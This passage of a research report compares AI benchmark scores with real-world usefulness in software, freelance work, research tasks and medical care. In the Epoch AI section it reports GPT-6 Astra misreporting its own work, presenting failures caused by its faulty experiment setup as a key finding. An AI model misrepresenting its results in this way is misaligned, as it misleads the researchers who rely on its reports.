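This is strong evidence against the level claim, because the code was the same and only the judge changed. A model that scores 60% does not produce acceptable repairs for 60% of the issues, even on the benchmark's own items.

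The evidence for the trend claim is much weaker. Scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR used only the models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The direction of the difference also varied among the three projects.

| Project | Score minus acceptance rate | Difference in yearly growth |
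|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 points | −12.1 points |
| Sphinx | 23.3 points | +21.4 points |
| pytest | 43.1 points | +23.7 points |

In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than scores, though chance could explain that as well.

In an appendix, METR gives each model's time horizon under both judges, and the two sets of horizons rank the models in different orders. METR did not set out to test the ranking claim, and it accepts that people can use benchmarks to compare models.

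| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first either way, but the three models in the middle are in reverse order. These estimates are rough, because most of the benchmark's items take a person less than an hour and METR had to extrapolate from them. But GPT-5's drop fits the reviews, in which its code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

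Maintainers rejected some changes because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some because they broke other code, and some because they did not fix the reported problem even though they passed the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, acceptance hardly improved, but many repairs that would once have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for quality. A buyer would have needed the benchmark score to see this progress and the acceptance rate to see that many of the repairs were still not ready to use.

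METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after feedback, and METR expects better prompting to fix many of the quality problems. The review was also somewhat artificial because maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks. They may have recognised some of the human repairs, which would have made the models look worse by comparison, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The repairs were small, and the human versions changed about 17 lines on average. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may not apply to the systems of late 2026.

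### Whether AI saves developers time

Even code that a maintainer would accept may not save time if a developer has to spend an hour explaining the task and checking the result. In early 2025, METR tested whether AI saved time for 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks from their own projects. It randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI, and tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use it.

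The trial tests the causal claim that AI makes developers more productive, not a claim about level, ranking or trend. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, and many people had assumed that such tools must help.

That result is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) published an update on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR reports that the returning developers' tasks took 18% less time with AI, which it writes as a "speedup" of −18%.

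| Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer ranges include no effect, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than its estimates. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and those who expected the most from it were the most likely to decline to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

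Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them but cuts the other three to an hour each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 73. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no time savings from AI.

There were smaller problems too. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and could not say how long the first task had taken. METR is considering trials that assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks but might discourage even more AI enthusiasts from taking part.

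More recent evidence comes from inside one AI company and is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a METR study from early November as finding that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Anthropic could remove confidential material before publication, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. The doubling should also not be read as an update to the 18% figure, because the speed of a company's research differs from the time a developer needs for a task.

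### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, built it with Scale AI from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural plans, animated advertisements and web applications. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. The median project took 11.5 hours of human work, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

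When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the later results.

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

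Some accounts give Fable 5 a rate of 16.1%. According to 新智元, that figure came from an interrupted evaluation of only 218 projects, and it would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all the others. The 15.8% corresponds to 38 of the full 240, so the evaluators probably graded the missing projects later. Anthropic's November model scored higher still, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out its gain on the index as large and important.

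The index is close enough to paid work that it can serve as a criterion for other benchmarks, and its results are strong evidence against treating their scores as measures of general usefulness. In February 2026 the best systems solved more than 80% of SWE-bench Verified, while the highest score on the index's freelance projects was still around 4% several months into the year. Few of those projects involve repairing Python code, which is what SWE-bench Verified tests, but headlines about an 80% score seldom include that qualification.

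The index also shows clear and fast improvement on real work, but part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may come from changes in the test. The newer models ran in better scaffolds with up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. These changes bring the test closer to how people use such systems, but measuring how much of the gain came from the models themselves would require rerunning an older model under the new conditions.

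Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge that opens both deliverables and assesses whether a client would accept the agent's. The center tuned the judge on four earlier models until its overall acceptance rate matched the human graders' rate of about 3%, then tested it on two new models.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
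| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so someone could have used it to tell which models were better. But it overstated their performance by a factor of two to three. It also exaggerated the improvement from the older models to Opus 4.8, which was about sixfold by the judge's verdicts and two and a half times by the human ones.

As models get better at producing work that looks finished, an AI judge tuned on earlier models' clumsier work becomes too generous. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, untextured mass. A client who opened the 3D file would notice this at once, but an AI judge that can't operate the software well would assess only the picture.

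OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, shows how much the choice of tasks affects scores. It covers 44 occupations from the industries that contribute most to the US economy, and experts compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with one made by a human professional. In the first results, they rated the best model's work at least as good as the human's in just under half of the comparisons. A month later, by a similar standard, the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. GDPval mostly asks for ordinary office files and supplies the material needed, whereas many of the freelance projects require 3D modelling, video or sound. Neither result measures performance on office work as a whole.

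### Two leading models at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which it understands better than anyone else. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* argued for picking tasks that people do regularly and checking from time to time how well AI does them. In that first attempt, in February 2026, the AI agents failed every task. Epoch AI then built a larger set of tasks, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received roughly the context that a new employee would, had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt at each task without human help.

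In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would use to judge an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this did not necessarily mean either model could do 65% of the job, because every output would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it, and the requirements a model met may have been the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about what those models could do. A researcher who trusted the rest of the report would have been worse off than with no report.

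In the November results reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index was no help in choosing between them for this work. The models also had weaknesses that the index doesn't measure. In research tasks they reused existing ideas and relied on first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

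The gap might not hold on other tests. October's test had only eleven tasks, so a model's average would fall seven points if its score on a single task dropped from 80% to zero. The same two models rank in the opposite order on GDPx, another test of professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2 on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and software engineering. A three-point difference on 206 tasks is about what chance would produce. Safety filters that block some requests in biology and cybersecurity also lowered both scores.

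The results also show signs of rapid change. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually drew an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Removing tasks once a model can do them makes sense for finding what remains difficult, but it makes progress look slower. If the charting task had stayed in the October set with a score of 100%, an average of 65% would have risen to 68%.

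### Time horizons and why they are getting harder to measure

Time horizons offer a different way to describe a trend, because they have no ceiling at 100%. METR times skilled people on each task and fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. In a simple form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and k is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

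METR's first dataset, from March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which METR published on 20 November, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. Horizons were around an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

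The report's full title adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure. One difficulty is establishing how long the tasks take people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. Another difficulty was that too few hard tasks were left. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

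Two reanalyses differ on the level and the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones. That could have happened if METR had given its hardest tasks to its fastest people, and the reanalysis had no data to rule this out.

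Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of the time horizon represent equal gains in ability. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Even when the doubling time is constant, progress in ability may be speeding up or slowing down, depending on where the models are on the scale.

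A more serious concern is that the trend may not carry over to work without checkable answers. The November update included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on tasks like these, but there is not yet a doubling time for them as reliable as the one for code.

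### Steady gains and sudden ones

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. On the Remote Labor Index, a model's success rate stays flat or rises slightly as human time increases, because other factors affect success more than task length does. For example, the models still can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some programming and digital art that would take a person hours.

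Researchers at MIT collected more than 17,000 workers' ratings of language models' output on realistic job tasks and found a similarly weak link between task length and success. They call this pattern a rising tide, in which models improve gradually on tasks of nearly every length, as opposed to a wave, in which models suddenly become capable of one group of tasks after another. The study is good evidence that the gains reach well beyond programming. However, it covers only tasks that suit a language model, and a favourable rating doesn't show that an employer would use the work.

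The formula for time horizons shows how such gradual gains could coexist with METR's fast doubling. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of the tasks of a certain length, and its horizon then doubles four times in little more than a year. Its success rate on those tasks rises to 88% if the curve is steep (k = 1.5), but only to 20% if it is flat (k = 0.3). Workers would see AI go from nearly useless to nearly reliable in the first case and improve modestly in the second, even though the horizon grew equally fast in both.

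How evaluators grade a task can also turn a steady gain into a sudden one. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which models handle long office projects with thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks. If a model meets each of a job's 20 requirements independently with probability p, it completes the whole job with probability p²⁰.

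| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of completing the whole job |
|---|---|
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real requirements aren't independent, so these figures are only a guide. They show how a modest rise in a rubric score, from 85% to 95%, can accompany a ninefold increase in the number of jobs that need no repair. Anyone who tracks only the rubric score will underestimate how soon the work becomes usable. The number of finished jobs may barely change for years and then rise faster than expected. The Remote Labor Index, which counts only whole projects, may be in the early part of such a rise.

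### Why a score and a job can differ

The best-supported explanation for the gap is the way the work was graded. In the maintainer study, automated tests and people judged the same code, so differences in the models' work can't account for the 24 points. Automated grading also went wrong on the freelance projects and, much less seriously, on GDPval, where OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts about five points less often than experts agreed with each other. Faulty tests in SWE-bench can also lower scores by rejecting good repairs, but the maintainers' reviews suggest that excessive leniency was the larger problem for these models.

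Missing context partly explains the maintainers' complaints about style, because a project's conventions often exist only in its contributors' habits, and a newcomer would break them too. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI gave the models it tested what it would give a new employee and they still fell short. Evaluators can also supply too much context, which removes the need to search for it. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes APEX-Agents, a test based on banking, consulting and law that does require a search. Professionals fill a mock workplace with mostly irrelevant files, and the model has to find the relevant ones, as people in these jobs do.

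The lack of feedback may matter more than these studies can show. People also need feedback, and the maintainers sent back about a third of the human repairs. The Center for AI Safety found that results improved when a critic agent reviewed each deliverable and the worker revised it, though it did not publish a separate figure for the effect. METR suggests that it would be better to compare how long people and AI agents take to finish a change, including rounds of review. A 24-point gap on the first attempt would cost a company little if one comment from a maintainer made most rejected repairs acceptable, but the company might be better off without the system if each repair needed an hour of an expert's time.

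Benchmarks leave out some parts of the job. An item in SWE-bench begins after someone has noticed a bug and decided that it is worth fixing. Models do worst on tasks that leave such decisions open, such as choosing an experiment or working out which finding matters. Developers also find these tasks the hardest to train on, because reinforcement learning needs a quick way to check whether an attempt succeeded. A benchmark made of checkable items therefore tends to sample the part of a job on which models are improving fastest, and a company that extrapolates from it will overestimate how well models can do the rest.

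## Benchmark scores and medical outcomes

Good medical advice from an AI system helps a patient only if the patient reports the symptoms that matter, someone acts on the advice, and the treatment works. An exam score is evidence mainly about the quality of the advice, because exam questions already include the relevant symptoms and nobody has to act on the answers. If the symptom report, the advice, the action and the treatment each succeed 80% of the time, independently of one another, 41% of patients benefit. Raising the success rate of the advice to 95% would increase that to only 49%.

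### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about a medical problem. *Nature Medicine* published their trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in February 2026. (Bean, a researcher at Oxford, also led the review of 445 benchmark papers.)

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed which of five actions, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, was best. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

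The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants each completed up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

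When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the people using the models named one, about 47% of the control group did.

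The fall from 94.9% to 34.5% probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that lists several conditions has more chances to be right than a person who names one, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The fall was much smaller for the course of action, which allowed only one answer. But the control group was scored the same way as the chatbot users and still named relevant conditions more often.

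### Where the right answer was lost

The researchers also searched the conversations to see whether a relevant condition ever came up.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

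Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, although the differences in conversation are within the margin of error.

Users sometimes missed the correct answer because they left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. A user with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two people described the student's headache to GPT-4o in very similar words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers treat this as inconsistency in the model, but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important sign of bleeding around the brain that a doctor would have asked about.

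The loss was even larger after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so users did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Two users seem to have treated the model like a person, one remarking that it "seemed pretty confident". Another withheld information to test the model's suggestions.

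### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

To test whether an ordinary benchmark would have predicted this, the researchers took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. For each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they compared the model's accuracy on the matching questions with the results of the people who had used it. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark. Their accuracy exceeded users' success rate at naming conditions in all 30 combinations and at choosing an action in 26. In several cases, the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. Model accuracy and user results were largely uncorrelated.

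This is strong evidence against a level claim. It is weaker evidence about rankings, because three models are too few to show whether the one with the best exam score helps people most. Some exam scores were also very noisy. For example, only six questions concerned tinnitus, so one answer changed that score by 17 percentage points.

Developers can make a test more realistic without paying participants by having a language model play the patient. The researchers also tried this, using GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge and telling it to use everyday language. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right action in 57.3%, both well above the human results. Their results also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients chose the right action 10 percentage points more often, real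 people did so only 2 or 3 points more often, and the two groups' rates of naming relevant conditions were unrelated.

The simulated patients behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. Simulated patients that left out symptoms and misread advice as people do might predict better, but their designers would first have to study real conversations to learn how often people make each mistake.

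### Newer models, real symptoms and trained users

The models in the trial were old, so the results may not apply to current ones. According to the news blog Crooks and Liars (2026), OpenAI said that current versions of ChatGPT answer health questions much better than the version in the trial, which it has phased out. The researchers also expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether people using them would do better. GPT-4o already mentioned a relevant condition about twice as often as its users named one, so better knowledge alone would leave much of the problem unsolved. A newer model could still do much better by asking more questions and explaining its advice clearly.

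An experiment at Google suggests how much a chatbot's questions affect its accuracy. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms, so the objection that people in the Oxford trial were only acting out a written scenario does not apply. Each user talked to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which followed one of five randomly assigned sets of instructions. One set let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four made the model gather more information before its final diagnosis, and its accuracy was about 28% higher on average. Standard questions from medical training and questions the model chose for itself worked about equally well. Because the model was the same in all five groups, its MedQA score could not have predicted the difference.

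Other clinicians read the conversations of 517 participants who had reported a clinician's diagnosis, then listed possible diagnoses themselves. The model's list of five was more likely than theirs to include the reported diagnosis (odds ratio 2.56). However, the clinicians could not question the patients, and only about 9% of all participants had reported a diagnosis. Breda and colleagues also scored the model's list, not what users concluded from it. Interviewing could recover much of what people leave out, but the Oxford participants also missed answers that were already on their screens.

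Researchers have also tested newer models in a dispute over the test format. A study had reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that the study had made ChatGPT Health choose a letter from A to D and had forbidden clarifying questions. They gave five newer models 17 scenarios of their own, both in an exam format and as ordinary patient messages. Overall accuracy was 64% with the exam format and 70% with the messages. Requiring a letter had a very large effect on the results for an asthma emergency.

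| Model | Correct with a forced letter | Correct in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

An exam can therefore understate or overstate a model's performance, by different amounts for different models, and the direction is hard to predict. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original study's exact prompts and removed the restrictions step by step, some models improved and others got worse. They tested the models without human users, and two of the models also graded the free answers. The experiment is good evidence that the 51.6% figure depends on the format, but it provides little evidence about whether people now get more from a chatbot than the Oxford participants did.

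Trained users may get more out of a model because they know which findings to report and can judge its suggestions. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those who used a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Doctors, despite their experience, do not always benefit. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomized trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses. In a later trial, it improved their decisions about patient care, but they took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors made better diagnoses with AI. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of the three trials.

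### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

All participants in those trials of doctors and students knew they were in an experiment, and most worked on written cases. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI advice during ordinary care. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but may ignore the advice.

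In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Kind of error | Reduction with AI | Visits needed to avoid one error |
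|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

Judging by the treatment figures, the share of visits with an error fell from roughly 55% to 48%. That is a useful improvement, but errors remained common. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

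The results also depended on things that no medical exam measures. Penda preferred a fast model to a reasoning model that was better at hard health questions, because slow advice reached clinicians after they had told the patient what would happen next. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts resolved only slightly more problems than colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda then coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their peers, and they began to act on more alerts.

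The physicians judged care from written records, which the tool also prompts clinicians to improve. If a clinician already knew that a patient had no allergies and wrote it down only after an alert, the alert improved the record without improving the patient's care. Researchers have to follow patients to find out whether the tool benefits them.

### Did the patients do better?

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a cluster-randomized trial of an AI tool at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned the 103 clinical officers, not the patients, to work with or without the tool. This avoids having the same clinician treat some patients with the tool and others without it, when what they learned from it could affect how they treat both groups.

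The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harmful events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who did not know the patient's group decided whether each reported event counted as treatment failure.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

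Failures were slightly more common with AI. But in their main analysis, the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians and estimated the odds of failure with AI at 0.77 times the odds without it, with a 95% range from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment matters because one clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. If failures were more common there for other reasons, the raw percentages would make the AI look worse than it was. The range includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial neither established a benefit nor ruled one out.

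Experts again rated the AI group's records more highly. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the recorded diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Yet the researchers found no difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with fever, or in treatment for high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model. The ratings are a surrogate endpoint and can improve without benefiting patients, as the suppression of irregular heartbeats did in CAST.

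Much of the model's good advice also went unused, as in the Oxford trial. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% and partly in another 57%. The experts thought the clinician's choice about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of the cases.

### How much a rare outcome can reveal

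About 98% of the patients in each group had no treatment failure, so the comparison depends on fewer than 200 events. The researchers had planned for a trial that could detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂:

n = 1.5 × 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

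The 7.84 comes from the 80% chance and the usual 5% significance threshold. The 1.5 is the researchers' allowance for the fact that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. With a failure rate of 2% without AI, the formula gives these totals for both groups together, before allowing for patients who drop out:

| Failure rate with AI | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | about 7,000 |
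| 1.5% | about 32,000 |
| 1.8% | about 220,000 |

If the tool prevents a quarter of failures, which is close to the adjusted estimate, a trial of this size would have only about a one in three chance of producing a statistically significant result. Yet that reduction, from 2.0% to 1.5%, would spare five patients in every thousand. Running the model costs four cents per patient, so many health systems would want it. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, but the tool could still be worthwhile.

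The trial also cannot show that the tool is free of rare harms. The researchers judged none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to be related to the AI, but they estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. They also note that Penda already audited its clinicians' work and that 14 days may be too short to see some benefits. A clinic with lower standards might gain more from the tool, or might lack the staff to get clinicians to use it.

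### Judging the record or examining the patient

In the Kenya trial, records improved but outcomes did not change. The trial may have been too small to detect a change in outcomes, or experts who only read the records may overestimate the improvement. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such overestimation at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

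Each of 660 patients first saw a community health worker, who wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and could revise the plan. The patient then saw a physician, who examined and treated them independently. Later the physician rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. Because an error initially fixed the order of the plans, the ratings cover only 491 later patients, with complete answers for about 450. This design let the researchers compare two plans for the same patient without anyone's treatment depending on the AI.

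The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after receiving the feedback, and for 95% they said it had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found something wrong with 64% of the original plans, and the revisions reduced this by only 0.9 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The revised plans left out a needed medicine less often, but they included more tests that the physicians thought were not useful.

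Academic doctors who saw only the written notes reviewed the plans for 59 of these patients. The drop in the share of plans with errors depended on who was judging.

| Judge of the same 59 patients' plans | Change in share with errors | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors, from the notes | −15.8 points | 4.4 |
| Physicians who had examined the patient | −3.6 points | 4.8 |

The researchers picked these patients because the physicians' ratings were unusual, so the figures do not describe patients in general. But they show that two kinds of expert can disagree about whether AI helped. Much of the disagreement concerned people with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors expected more benefit than the physicians did from the extra treatment the AI recommended for them. Abaluck and colleagues leave open who was right. The academic doctors had more training and may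 have known more about long-term risks, but the physicians had met the patients and may have known which treatments those patients would keep up.

Laboratory tests are less open to this kind of dispute. The researchers tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infections, regardless of what the health workers had planned. After the AI's feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests and more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. They did not order tests for a significantly larger share of the patients who had these conditions.

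The health workers also had trouble picking out good advice. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plan closer to the physician's. The Oxford participants were not much better at choosing among suggested conditions. Keeping a person in charge of the decision, a common safeguard against bad AI advice, works only if that person can recognise such advice.

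### A screening tool tested in its actual use

The best evidence that medical AI can improve on existing care comes from a narrower task, breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Normally, two radiologists read each woman's X-ray images. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and rated the risk of cancer, which helped decide whether one or two of them would read the images.

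The trial compared two complete ways of running a screening programme, including the radiologists and how they used the software. The result therefore reflects any tendency of the radiologists to ignore the software's good advice or trust its bad advice. The software also receives the images in a standard form, so nobody has to know which symptoms to mention.

Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms. According to ecancer (2026), interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. That reduction would give a programme short of radiologists a reason to want the software even if it found no extra cancers.

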